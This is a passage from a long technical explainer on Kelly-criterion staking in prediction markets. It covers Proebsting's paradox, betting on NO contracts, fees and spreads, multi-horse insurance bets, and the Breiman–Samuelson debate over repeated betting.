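The same error in the stake reduces growth more on a cheap contract. For example, an error of one percentage point reduces growth nearly 50 times as much with a belief of 0.10 and a price of $0.05 as with a belief of 0.95 and a price of $0.90. One reason is that 1% of the bankroll buys 18 times as many contracts at $0.05 as at $0.90.

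At even money, where m = 0.50, the loss in growth simplifies to ε²/(8p(1 − p)). Meister omits a factor of one half and prints ε²/(4p(1 − p)), which is twice as large. For Kelly's noisy wire, which is right 60% of the time, staking 30% instead of 20% lowers growth per game from 0.0201 to 0.0147, a loss of 0.0054. The corrected formula gives 0.0052, compared with 0.0104 from the printed one.

The missing factor doesn't affect Meister's main point, that the loss in growth rate grows with the square of the error in the stake. He contrasts this with the probability of missing a wealth target after a fixed number of bets. A small error ε changes the logarithm of that probability roughly in proportion to ε, so small errors matter more to someone with a target and a deadline.

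### Betting again with contracts already in hand

Suppose that earlier bets will leave the bettor with A dollars if the event happens and B dollars if it doesn't. Spending another x dollars on YES contracts at the current price m gives an expected log wealth of

p ln(A + x(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(B − x)

Earlier bets change only the constants A and B. Each logarithm still contains a linear function of x, so the problem is still concave and has one solution. Beuoy's rule of betting in proportion to cash plus the market value of existing contracts gives that solution. This total is V = mA + (1 − m)B, and the best final wealth is pV/m if the event happens and (1 − p)V/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

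This rule leads to Proebsting's paradox, which the computer scientist Todd Proebsting emailed to Thorp. *Subtle price discrimination and surplus extraction under uncertainty* (Zambrano, 2014) analyzes it in detail. A bettor believes that an event has a probability of 0.50. A bookmaker offers odds of 2 to 1, equivalent to a price of one third, and the bettor stakes 25% of their wealth. The bookmaker then improves the odds to 5 to 1, equivalent to a price of one sixth, and the bettor's belief doesn't change. Under the Kelly criterion, the bettor now stakes another 22.5% of their original wealth, for a total of 47.5%. If the bookmaker had offered 5 to 1 from the start, the Kelly stake would have been only 40%. The bettor seems to stake more because some of the bets were at worse odds.

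A bettor with $1,000 spends $250 on the first bet, which buys 750 contracts and leaves $750 in cash. When the price falls to one sixth, those contracts are worth $125, so the bettor's wealth is $875. The Kelly stake at the new price is 40% of $875, or $350. The bettor already has $125 in contracts and buys another $225 worth. The total spent is $475, which is the $350 stake plus the $125 the bettor lost when the price fell.

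| | 5 to 1 from the start | 2 to 1, then 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent | $400 | $475 |
| Contracts | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| Wealth if the event happens | $3,000 | $2,625 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | $600 | $525 |

The second bettor has spent more but holds fewer contracts, because the first 750 each cost twice the later price. This bettor is 12.5% poorer in both outcomes, which exactly matches the fall in V.

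Zambrano argues that the average odds are irrelevant to the second decision. At 5 to 1, the bettor can give up $1 in the losing outcome to gain $5 in the winning one, whatever the earlier bets cost. Zambrano also explains why the bettor doesn't spend less in total after a loss in value. A poorer bettor accepts less wealth in both outcomes, including the losing one, where the remaining cash is all the bettor has. When that cash falls from $600 to $525, the total spent rises from $400 to $475.

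Zambrano proves the result for every increasing and strictly concave utility function, not just the logarithm, when the event has an even chance. It also applies to a cautious bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount. That bettor stakes 20% if the odds are 5 to 1 from the start, but stakes 12.5% twice, or 25% in total, if the odds improve along the way.

Thorp extended the example to odds of 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1 and so on. The bettor stakes a quarter of their remaining cash on each new offer, so after ten offers they have less than 6% of their original wealth in cash. As the offers continue, the amount at risk approaches the whole bankroll, on an event that the bettor thinks has a 50% chance of happening.

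Each stake in this sequence is correct if the bettor expects no further offers. Expecting the odds to improve can change the best stake. If the bettor in the original paradox had known there was a 50% chance of a later offer at 5 to 1, the best first stake at 2 to 1 would have been zero.

Concavity makes the first dollars staked worth more to the bettor than later ones, so a bookmaker who knows how the bettor chooses stakes can offer poor odds on the first part of a bet and good odds only on the rest. Zambrano proves that a bookmaker can use such a schedule of odds to make a Kelly bettor stake almost everything for almost no expected growth. For example, a bettor with $1,000 who believes the chance of winning is 0.50 might stake $900 and end with $100 after a loss or about $10,200 after a win. The expected growth in log wealth is only 0.01, but the bettor accepts because every other stake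 on the schedule gives less.

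## What to do when the belief is below the price

Suppose the bettor with $1,000 now thinks the probability of an interest rate cut is 0.25, while the YES contract still costs $0.40. The Kelly formula gives a stake of (0.25 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = −25% of the bankroll, or −$250. The bettor can't spend a negative amount on contracts, so the right action depends on what the market sells.

### When only YES is for sale

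A bookmaker who takes bets on the winner of a tournament usually lets people back a team but not bet against it. If YES is the only contract on offer, a bettor who thinks it is overpriced should buy none.

The slope of the growth rate at a stake of zero is (p − m)/m, which is −0.375 here. Because the growth rate is concave, it keeps falling as the stake rises, so any bet is worse than none. Staking $100, for instance, lowers expected log wealth by 0.044, which is as bad for this bettor as a certain loss of $43, although the expected loss is only $37.50.

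*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) uses this rule in a model of horse racing where people can only back horses.

### When NO is for sale

A NO contract has its own price, 1 − m, and the bettor gives it a probability of 1 − p of paying out. Putting these into the usual formula gives the stake on NO:

((1 − p) − (1 − m))/(1 − (1 − m)) = (m − p)/m

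In the example this is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. The bettor spends $375 on 625 NO contracts at $0.60 each and keeps $625 in cash. If the cut doesn't come, the contracts pay $625 and wealth rises to $1,250. If it does, the bettor is left with the $625 in cash. Beygelzimer and colleagues also write the NO stake as 1 − p − bp, where b is the net odds on YES. Here that is 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.25, which is also 37.5%.

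As with a YES bet, wealth is multiplied by the bettor's belief in the outcome that occurs divided by its price, which is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 if NO occurs and 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 if YES occurs. Expected growth is therefore still D(p‖m), about 0.050 in the example. The bettor values this bet as much as a certain gain of $51, and could not make it if the market sold only YES.

This calculation takes the belief of 0.25 as given. Whether the bettor should first move it towards the price is a separate question.

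### What the negative number means

The −25% is the value of the YES contracts that the bettor would sell if the exchange let people sell contracts they don't own. Selling 625 contracts at $0.40 brings in $250, which is 25% of $1,000. If the cut comes, the bettor owes $1 on each contract, or $625 in all. A careful exchange would want to hold that $625 from the start, so the bettor would have to add $375 in collateral to the $250 from the sale.

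If the cut doesn't come, the bettor keeps the $250 and has $1,250. If it does, the bettor pays out $625 and has $625 left. Buying NO gives the same results, so the −25% and the 37.5% describe the same position, 0.625 contracts per dollar of wealth. The 25% is the money the sale brings in, and the 37.5% is the money at risk, both as shares of wealth.

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) interpret a negative result from the Kelly formula as an instruction to short the contract, or sell it without owning it. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise treat a negative number of contracts as a sell order.

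Dropping the minus sign and staking 25% on NO is an error. To convert the YES formula's result into a stake on NO, the bettor has to multiply its absolute value by (1 − m)/m, which is 1.5 at a price of $0.40. At a price of $0.50 the multiplier is 1, so someone who tests the wrong method only on even-money bets won't notice the error.

| Price m | Belief p | Result of the YES formula | Correct stake on NO |
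|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.2% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | −25% | 37.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | −10% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | −50% | 5.6% |

In the running example, staking 25% on NO instead of 37.5% gives up only about an eighth of the expected growth. At a YES price of $0.05, the same mistake gives up more than nine tenths of it, because the bettor stakes far too little. The mistake is worst when YES is expensive. Staking 50% of wealth on NO at $0.10 instead of 5.6% gives an expected growth of −0.33, which is as bad as a certain loss of 28% of the bettor's wealth.

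A bettor who already owns YES contracts can sell those first. Suppose the bettor bought 625 YES contracts when their belief was 0.55, and bad news then lowers it to 0.25 while the price stays at $0.40. The bettor should now hold 625 NO contracts. They can sell all the YES contracts and buy 625 NO contracts. Or they can keep the YES contracts and buy 1,250 NO contracts with their remaining $750. Half of the NO contracts would then pair with the YES contracts, and the exchange would pay $625 for the pairs. Either way, the bettor ends up with $625 in cash and 625 NO contracts.

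### Spreads and fees

With a single price, the bettor should buy a contract unless their belief exactly equals that price. Real exchanges have two prices for a YES contract. The ask is the lowest price at which someone will sell one, and the bid is the highest price at which someone will buy one. The spread is the gap between them.

Suppose the ask is $0.41 and the bid is $0.39. Buying NO has the same effect as selling YES at the bid, so it costs 1 − 0.39, or $0.61. A bettor with a belief of 0.40 would lose a cent per contract on average by buying either side. Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, give the general rule. If YES costs a and NO costs n, the Kelly stakes are

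- (p − a)/(1 − a) on YES, if p is above a
- ((1 − p) − n)/(1 − n) on NO, if p is below 1 − n
- nothing, if p lies between 1 − n and a

The width of this no-bet band is a + n − 1, the amount by which the two prices together exceed $1. This is the bookmaker's margin when the prices come from a bookmaker. At odds of 10/11 on each of two players, a bettor who puts a player's chance of winning between 0.476 and 0.524 should bet on neither.

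A bookmaker can choose the width of the band. Zhu and colleagues work out the most profitable width when all the customers are Kelly bettors, and it depends on how much the customers disagree. In one set of examples, the bookmaker believes an event has a probability of 0.5, and the customers form two equal camps whose beliefs average 0.55 and 0.45. The best band is then five to seven percentage points wide. When the camps average 0.75 and 0.25, the best prices are 0.707 for YES and 0.634 for NO. About a fifth of the customers have beliefs between 0.366 and 0.707 and should not bet, but the rest disagree with the bookmaker enough to pay the high prices.

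A fee per contract widens the band in the same way as a spread. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (2026), a paper on automated pricing, proves the equivalence: charging a fee on every trade at price m is the same as selling at m plus the fee and buying at m minus the fee. Polymarket currently charges

fee per contract = rate × m(1 − m)

The fee rate is 0.01 for economics, 0.05 for sports, finance and elections, and zero for geopolitics. For 100 contracts at $0.40, the fee is $0.24 at a rate of 0.01 and $1.20 at a rate of 0.05. In a filing with US regulators, Kalshi described a fee of the same form, with a rate of 0.07 and the total rounded up to the next cent. Kalshi explained the formula as a percentage of expected earnings, which are the possible profit on a contract, 1 − m, times the probability m that the price implies.

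The table shows the no-bet band for these rates, first with a single price of $0.40 and then with a bid of $0.39 and an ask of $0.41.

| Rate | Band with no spread | Width in points | Band with a 2-cent spread | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.390 to 0.410 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.398 to 0.402 | 0.5 | 0.388 to 0.412 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.388 to 0.412 | 2.4 | 0.378 to 0.422 | 4.4 |
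| 0.07 | 0.383 to 0.417 | 3.4 | 0.373 to 0.427 | 5.4 |

The spread matters much more than the fee for an interest rate contract on Polymarket, but about as much as the fee for an election contract at the same prices.

A bettor outside the band should treat the fee as part of the price. At a rate of 0.05, a NO contract priced at $0.60 costs $0.612 with the fee. For a bettor with a belief of 0.25, the stake, including the fee, falls from 37.5% to 35.6% of wealth, and expected growth falls by about a seventh. The fee removes a much larger share of expected growth when the disagreement is small. A bettor with a belief of 0.42 expects to make two cents on a $0.40 YES contract before the fee and 0.8 cents after it. Since growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between belief and price, the fee removes about 84% of this bettor's expected growth.

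Polymarket charges fees only to takers, whose orders trade immediately against an existing offer, and not to makers, who post an offer and wait for someone to accept it. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a test of trading programs on recorded Kalshi data, applies a rate of 0.07 to takers and a quarter of that to makers. A bettor who posts an offer to buy at $0.39 saves most or all of the fee and doesn't pay the spread, but may never get the contracts.

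Fees also change. An earlier version of Polymarket's *Fees* listed a rate of 0.05 for economics, five times the current one. Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule* sets separate terms for the American exchange. A bettor with a small edge should look up the current fee before each bet.

Time can widen the band too. In the racing model of Makowski and colleagues, the bettor looks at one race at a time, and a bet ties up the bettor's money for as long as it takes to look at another race. Accepting a mediocre bet can therefore mean missing a good one. The bettor should bet only if the expected growth reaches a threshold r, which solves

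r = average of max(X − r, 0)

where X is the growth available from the best bet in a race. If X follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the threshold is about 57% of the average X. The bettor then skips some 43% of races, even though each of them offers positive expected growth. If the average is 0.01, a contract at $0.40 is worth buying only with a belief above about 0.45. The model assumes that the bettor can't hold two bets at once, so a bettor who stakes small amounts in many markets can be much less selective.

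### When to back an overpriced outcome

The best plan can include a bet on an outcome whose price is higher than the bettor's belief if there are three or more outcomes and the bookmaker charges a margin. Kelly found this when he studied racetracks that keep part of the money bet, a share he called the "track take".

Suppose three horses are running, and a bookmaker sells a contract on each.

| Horse | Belief | Price | Belief ÷ price |
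|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Birch | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Cedar | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The prices add up to $1.07, so the bookmaker's margin is seven cents. Only Ash is priced below the bettor's belief. The Kelly criterion still puts about 16% of the bettor's wealth on Birch, even though a dollar bet on Birch loses about six cents on average and the zero-stake rule seems to exclude it.

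Long gives a simple rule for choosing which outcomes to back. Let c be the fraction of wealth that the bettor keeps in cash. The bettor should back an outcome if its belief divided by its price is greater than c. For a given set of backed outcomes, the cash fraction is

c = (1 − sum of their beliefs)/(1 − sum of their prices)

and the stake on each is its belief minus c times its price. The bettor can find the right set by starting with everything in cash and adding outcomes in order, beginning with the highest ratio of belief to price:

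1. With no bets, c is 1. The ratio for Ash is 1.33, so the bettor backs Ash, and c falls to 0.40/0.55, or 0.727.
2. The ratio for Birch is 0.94, which is above 0.727. The bettor backs Birch as well, and c falls to 0.10/0.23, or 0.435.
3. The ratio for Cedar is 0.33, which is below 0.435, so the bettor stops.

The bettor stakes 0.60 − 0.435 × 0.45, or about 40% of the bankroll, on Ash and 0.30 − 0.435 × 0.32, or about 16%, on Birch, and keeps the other 43% in cash. Kelly's original procedure gives the same answer. He ranked the outcomes in this order, calculated c for each possible cut-off, and chose the smallest positive value.

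The next table compares this plan with the best bet on Ash alone, for a bettor with $1,000.

| | Ash only | Ash and Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Stake on Ash | $273 | $404 |
| Stake on Birch | $0 | $161 |
| Cash | $727 | $435 |
| Wealth if Ash wins | $1,333 | $1,333 |
| Wealth if Birch wins | $727 | $938 |
| Wealth if Cedar wins | $727 | $435 |
| Expected growth | 0.045 | 0.070 |

The bet on Birch insures the bet on Ash. A homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average claim is worth because the money comes when the homeowner badly needs it, and the Birch contracts likewise pay out when Ash has lost. A bettor who has backed only Ash has $727 left if Birch wins, so an extra dollar then adds 1.375 times as much to log wealth as it would have added to the original $1,000. A dollar bet on Birch returns 94 cents on average, and multiplying that by 1.375 gives 1.29. A dollar kept in cash is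 worth exactly 1 by the same measure, so the bettor should move some cash to Birch.

This insurance lets the bettor stake more on Ash. The two bets together leave the bettor $210 better off if Birch wins and $292 worse off if Cedar wins, but the bettor thinks Birch is three times as likely to win as Cedar. Expected wealth also rises, from $1,091 to $1,125, because the extra expected profit on Ash exceeds the expected loss on Birch.

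A contract on Cedar would insure against the remaining risk, but $0.30 is too much for a one-in-ten chance of $1. In any case, one contract on each of the three horses costs $1.07 and pays exactly $1 whoever wins, so the bettor would do better to keep the money in cash than to back all three. Long (2026) notes in *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* that a margin typically guarantees that the bettor keeps some cash and leaves at least one outcome unbacked.

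The exception can't arise with only two outcomes, because insuring a YES bet would mean buying NO as well, and with a margin each such pair costs more than the $1 it pays. The exception also requires at least one outcome with a belief above its price. The cash fraction starts at 1, so without such an outcome the bettor stops at once and bets nothing.

Kelly's result also depends on which contracts the market sells. Backing both Ash and Birch is partly a bet against Cedar, because a contract on Ash and a contract on Birch together cost $0.77 and pay $1 unless Cedar wins. If the bookmaker also sold a NO contract on Cedar for $0.72, the bettor could get the same payout for five cents less. The best plan would then be to spend $543 on NO contracts on Cedar, $100 on Ash and nothing on Birch. Both bets would have a positive expected profit, and expected growth would rise from 0.070 to 0.101.

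The exception extends to parlays, which are single bets that pay only if several selections all win. Long proves that when events are independent and the bookmaker multiplies the odds together, a parlay belongs in the best plan exactly when the bettor would back each of its selections separately. Suppose the bettor has the same beliefs and faces the same prices in a second race. A parlay on Birch and Birch's counterpart in the second race costs about $0.102 per contract, and the bettor gives it a probability of 0.09. The expected loss is 12%, about twice the loss on Birch alone, but the best plan still puts 2.6% of the bettor's wealth on this parlay and nothing on any parlay that includes Cedar.

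## What repeated betting proves, and the dispute over it

Suppose the bettor in the running example finds the same bet repeatedly. Each time, a YES contract costs $0.40 and the event's true frequency is 0.55, as the bettor believes. The events are unrelated, and each contract pays out before the bettor buys the next. If the bettor goes on long enough, the Kelly stake of 25% is almost certain to produce more wealth than any other fixed stake. Nobody disputes this result, but people disagree about whether it gives a bettor a reason to use the Kelly stake.

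### Why the Kelly bettor gets ahead

A bettor who stakes a fraction f on each of N bets and wins W of them adds this amount to log wealth:

W ln(1 + bf) + (N − W) ln(1 − f)

Dividing by N gives the average growth per bet. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins W/N tends to p with probability one, so average growth tends to

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) = G(f)

The growth rate G, defined as an expectation for a single bet, is also the rate at which one bettor's wealth grows over a long series of bets.

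Suppose two bettors face the same bets, one staking 25% and the other a different fraction f. The gap between their log wealths, divided by N, tends to G(0.25) − G(f), which is positive, so after some point the gap never returns to zero. This is the argument behind Kelly's claim that his gambler will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of a gambler using any other fixed fraction.

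The Kelly bettor can take a long time to get ahead. Against someone who stakes 50%, the Kelly bettor has about a 93% chance of being ahead after 100 bets. Against someone who stakes 20%, the chance is only 62% after 100 bets and 82% after 1,000. It reaches 99.9% after about 10,000 bets, or 27 years of betting once a day.

### Breiman's theorems

Kelly admitted that he had compared his gambler only with others who also bet in a fixed way. Someone who bet more after losses, for example, might have done better. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Leo Breiman allowed rivals to choose each stake by any rule based on past results. He assumed independent repetitions of the same game, a finite number of outcomes and money that can be divided without limit.

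His proof follows the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's. Suppose the rival stakes f on the next bet. In the running example, the ratio changes on average by the factor

0.55 × (1 + 1.5f)/1.375 + 0.45 × (1 − f)/0.75 = 0.4(1 + 1.5f) + 0.6(1 − f) = 1

The expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is 1 for every f, so no rule for choosing stakes can raise it. After any number of bets, the rival therefore has at most a 10% chance of being ten times as rich as the Kelly bettor, because a higher chance would make the expected ratio more than 1.

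Breiman proved that the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit with probability one. Whether that limit is zero depends on the total expected growth the rival gives up by not using the Kelly stake on each bet. If the total is infinite, as it is for any other fixed stake, the limit is zero, and the Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds any multiple of the rival's.

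If the total is finite, the rival may stay ahead forever. Suppose a rival stakes 50% on the first bet and the Kelly stake of 25% on every later one. They have a 55% chance of winning the first bet, and if they do, they remain 27% richer than the Kelly bettor however long they play. Kelly's claim that his bettor will "stay ahead" therefore doesn't extend to rivals who vary their stakes.

Breiman also studied how long a bettor takes to reach a target. As the target grows, the average number of extra bets that a rival needs approaches

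(total expected growth given up)/(growth rate at the Kelly stake)

Skipping one bet gives up 0.0457 in expected log growth, which takes exactly one extra bet to recover. Staking 50% once gives up 0.0498, which takes about 1.09 extra bets. A rival who always stakes 20% keeps falling further behind, and needs roughly 157 bets to multiply their money by 1,000, compared with roughly 151 for the Kelly bettor.

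The formula requires that the possible changes in log wealth are not all multiples of one number. The running example meets this condition, because no combination of wins and losses brings the Kelly bettor back to exactly $1,000. The result also applies only to distant targets. Breiman couldn't find the fastest strategy for a given target. He guessed that the bettor should bet the Kelly stake when their wealth is below some threshold, which he didn't specify, and above it bet just enough for a win to reach the target.

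Breiman's last theorem is about a bettor who has a fixed number of even-money bets and wants the best chance of reaching a target. With one bet left, a 60% chance of winning and a need to double the money, the bettor should stake everything and succeeds 60% of the time. A Kelly bettor stakes only 20%, so can't reach the target. Breiman proved that as the number of bets grows, the largest gap between the Kelly bettor's chance of success and the best possible chance, over all targets, shrinks to zero.

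### One hundred bets

The next table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 bets at the Kelly stake and at twice that stake. The final amount depends on the number of wins but not on their order.

| Wins | Chance of at least this many | Wealth at a 25% stake | Wealth at a 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 98% | $225 | less than 1 cent |
| 50 | 87% | $4,660 | $1.26 |
| 55 | 54% | $96,500 | $662 |
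| 60 | 18% | $2.0 million | $348,000 |
| 65 | 3% | $41 million | $183 million |

If the bettor wins 55 of 100 bets, the expected number, the 25% stake multiplies wealth by about 96, while the 50% stake leaves about 66% of the starting wealth. Yet expected wealth grows by 9.4% per bet at the 25% stake and by 18.75% at the 50% stake. Over 100 bets, expected wealth grows about 7,800-fold at the 25% stake and 29-million-fold at the 50% stake.

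The second average is so high because of a few very lucky runs. More than half of it comes from cases with 81 or more wins, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 23 million. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation*, a 2024 paper, compares log wealth to a substance that drifts and spreads out. Typical wealth grows at the rate of the drift, while the mean grows at roughly the drift plus half the variance of log wealth per bet. A bigger stake always increases this sum, even when the drift is negative.

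The drift is G(f), which in the example turns negative at a stake of about 49%. Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing this critical fraction. In the limit, a bettor who always stakes less becomes infinitely rich and one who always stakes more ends with nothing, although both have the same correct belief and every bet is favourable. Just above the critical fraction the decline is slow, so a bettor who stakes 50% still has about a 41% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets.

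Fifty-five wins is also the median in 100 bets, so the Kelly bettor's median wealth is $96,500. No other fixed stake gives a higher median, because (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60 is the best stake for a bettor who wins exactly 55% of the time. An earlier proof that the Kelly stake maximises median wealth relied on a very long series of bets. *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* (Ethier, 2004) showed that the result holds more generally.

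The Kelly stake only approximately maximizes median wealth when the number of bets is small. In ten bets, the median number of wins is 6, and the fixed stake with the highest median wealth is 33%. In a single bet, the median result is a win, so the stake with the highest median wealth is 100%.

### Beating one opponent once

If two bettors compete to have more money after a single bet, the Kelly stake alone is a poor choice. An opponent who stakes 26% comes out slightly ahead whenever the event happens, which is 55% of the time.

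In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011, first published in 1980), Bell and Cover solve the contest by letting each player gamble at fair odds before investing. The best strategy is to exchange each dollar for a random amount between $0 and $2, with all amounts equally likely, and then invest the result at the Kelly stake.

This again follows from the ratio that Breiman used. Let R be the opponent's final wealth divided by what the Kelly stake would have produced without the initial gamble. The opponent wins if the random amount is below R, and the probability of that is at most R/2. Since R averages at most 1, the opponent wins at most half the time. Against the stake of 26%, the opponent's 55% chance of winning falls to exactly 50%.

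Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, extend this to any contest in which a player's reward depends on the ratio of the two final wealths and never falls as that ratio rises. The initial gamble depends on the reward, but the portfolio is always the one that maximises expected log wealth. They conclude that good short-term and long-run performance don't essentially conflict. This holds for someone who wants to do well relative to an opponent. A bettor who cares only about their own wealth has no use for the initial gamble, which adds risk without adding expected wealth, so the theorem gives them no reason to adopt the Kelly stake.

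### Samuelson's objection

In a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) accepted that the Kelly strategy makes it "virtually certain" that an investor will end up with more wealth after a long series of investments, but denied that this makes it the best strategy, or even approximately the best. An expected-utility maximiser weighs each outcome by both its probability and how much it matters to them, and a very unlikely outcome can matter a great deal.

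His counterexample uses utility functions of the form w^γ/γ, where γ is any number other than zero. Expected utility after N bets is the utility of starting wealth multiplied by

[p(1 + bf)^γ + (1 − p)(1 − f)^γ]^N

The number of bets appears only as an exponent, so the best stake is the same for one bet as for a million, and a longer horizon doesn't move it closer to the Kelly stake. The table shows the best stakes in the running example. Logarithmic utility is the limiting case as γ approaches zero.

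| Utility of wealth w | Best stake | Median after 100 bets | Mean after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/w | 12.4% | 31 times | 94 times |
| ln w | 25% | 96 times | 7,800 times |
| √w | 48.6% | 1.2 times | 18 million times |
| w | 100% | 0 | 68 trillion times |

After 1,000 bets, the bettor with utility √w, who stakes 48.6%, has about a 2 in a million chance of being richer than the Kelly bettor. But under that utility function, staking 48.6% gives about 47,000 times as much expected utility as the Kelly stake. With more bets, the chance gets smaller and the advantage in expected utility gets larger.

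The bettor with utility −1/w is more cautious than the Kelly bettor. For this bettor, 100 bets at the Kelly stake are worth exactly as much as no bets at all. A single bet leaves the expected value of 1/w unchanged, because

0.55/1.375 + 0.45/0.75 = 0.40 + 0.60 = 1

and so does any number of bets. The two terms are always m and 1 − m, so the same is true at every belief and price. The cautious bettor knows that the Kelly stake would probably make them rich, but is put off by the roughly 7% chance of losing money over 100 bets. A longer series makes a loss less likely but allows larger ones, and for this bettor the two effects cancel out.

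Samuelson had questioned the appeal to large numbers before. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he discussed a colleague who turned down a single favourable bet that could lose him $100 but would take a hundred of them. Samuelson replied that someone badly hurt by losing $100 would certainly be hurt by losing $10,000, which could happen in a hundred bets. He restated his case against Kelly in words of one syllable in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), where he conceded that the maximiser of mean log wealth would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

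Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) generalize the objection in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They show that over a long horizon, an investor with one of these power utilities should hold the Kelly portfolio for a distorted frequency of good and bad outcomes. That frequency is 69% wins for the √w bettor and 47% for the −1/w bettor. Series with such a frequency become extremely rare as the number of bets grows, but they still dominate expected utility. The distortion disappears only for logarithmic utility.

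Over a long enough horizon, the √w bettor should refuse even a tiny permanent cut in the growth rate in exchange for learning in advance what share of the bets will win. Almost all the expected utility comes from series in which about 69% of the bets win, and the bettor's stake is already right for those.

Eden and colleagues don't say whether people should care so much about rare events. They mention the view that decision-makers driven by negligible chances of enormous rewards are fanatics. That criticism applies to the √w bettor, who gains only 19% in a typical series of 100 bets. It is weaker against the −1/w bettor, who wants to bet less.

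### Replies to the objection

William Ziemba defends the Kelly criterion in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), but says that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He illustrates them with a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 runs starting with $1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 made no profit, and the lowest final balance was $18.

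Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought that part of the dispute was about words. Markowitz argued that if one portfolio is certain to overtake another eventually and then stay ahead for ever, it is reasonable to say that it does better in the long run. He added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it. When it overtakes the other also depends on luck, so nobody can name a date by which it will have done so.

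Kelly, writing before Samuelson's criticism, said he chose the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of the value his gambler placed on money. This explains why G measures long-run growth but not why a gambler should want to maximise it, and Kelly didn't claim otherwise. He conceded that if the game stopped after N bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke compared with having a fortune. For an endless game, he wrote that "we will assume" the gambler maximises G.

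Kelly advises the gambler who can't reinvest to stake the whole weekly dollar, which does show that his reasoning differs from logarithmic utility. At the odds in the running example, someone with logarithmic utility who had to live each week on whatever was left of that week's dollar would stake only 25 cents. Kelly's advice makes sense if the gambler cares about the total after many weeks, so even here the right stake depends on what the money is for.

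Ethier argues that maximising the median is desirable. The bettor has an even chance of matching or beating the median, whereas the mean may depend on events that nobody will ever see. But the median doesn't reflect how bad the worse half of the outcomes are. A homeowner who wanted the highest median wealth at the end of the year would never buy fire insurance, because most houses don't burn down.

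The physicist Ole Peters tries to justify maximising expected log wealth without appealing to preferences. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he argues that expected wealth is an average over many parallel copies of the bettor, while a real bettor lives through one series of bets and can't go back, so the relevant quantity is the growth of wealth averaged over time. When gains compound, maximising this average is mathematically the same as maximising expected log wealth. Peters thinks Bernoulli found the right formula by accident, without this argument in mind, since he also accepted a square-root utility function, which doesn't have this connection to growth over time. Peters adds that people can choose a utility function that justifies reckless behaviour.

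The argument shows why typical and expected wealth differ, and why a bettor might care more about typical wealth. But time averages stop being random only in an infinite series. After 100 bets at the Kelly stake, average growth per bet has an expected value of 0.046 and a standard deviation of 0.030. A bettor still has to decide how much a possible bad result matters, and Samuelson argues that people may reasonably decide this differently.

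The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang object that Peters puts too much weight on long-run growth and too little on individual preferences. They describe a one-off choice in which maximising growth leads to a bad decision. For example, a person with $1,000 might have to either lose $990 for certain or take a gamble that almost always pays $1 million but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Because total loss is possible, the gamble's expected log growth is minus infinity, so a person maximising growth would choose to lose the $990. Logarithmic utility leads to the same choice, though most people would prefer the gamble.

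### A bet that happens only once

Most prediction market contracts are about events that won't be repeated, such as a particular election. The law of large numbers doesn't apply to a bettor who makes one such bet and then stops. For that bettor, the stake that gives the highest median wealth is the whole bankroll.

But the argument from growth also works for many bets on unrelated events, at different prices and with different beliefs. The total change in log wealth is still the sum of the changes from each bet. If no small group of bets dominates that sum, the average change per bet will be close to the average of the expected changes. Bell and Cover (1988) show that to maximise expected log wealth at the end of a series, the bettor only has to maximise it for each bet in turn, given what has happened so far, without knowing what later bets will be on offer. *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic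 utility*, a forum post, makes the similar practical point that the rule is useful to people who can repeat and compound their bets.

The number of bets needed depends on the bettor's edge. For a Kelly bettor with a modest edge, the variance of log wealth per bet is about twice the growth rate G, so expected growth equals one standard deviation after roughly 2/G bets. That takes about 44 bets in the running example and about 1,100, or 21 years of weekly bets, for Thorp's coin, which wins 53% of the time at even money.

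For a single bet, the Kelly stake is best for a bettor with logarithmic utility, and the best stake for other bettors depends on their attitude to risk. A bettor with $1,000 who is offered a $0.40 contract with a 55% chance of winning should spend $124 if their utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, $250 if it is logarithmic and $486 if it is √w.

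## When the belief may be wrong and the price may be right

The results about repeated betting assumed that the bettor's belief equals the true frequency. Suppose the bettor in the running example still believes the probability is 0.55 and still pays $0.40 for a YES contract, but such events happen only 45% of the time. The bettor is right that the contracts are too cheap, but will eventually lose almost everything by repeatedly staking the full 25%.

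### Growth under a mistaken belief

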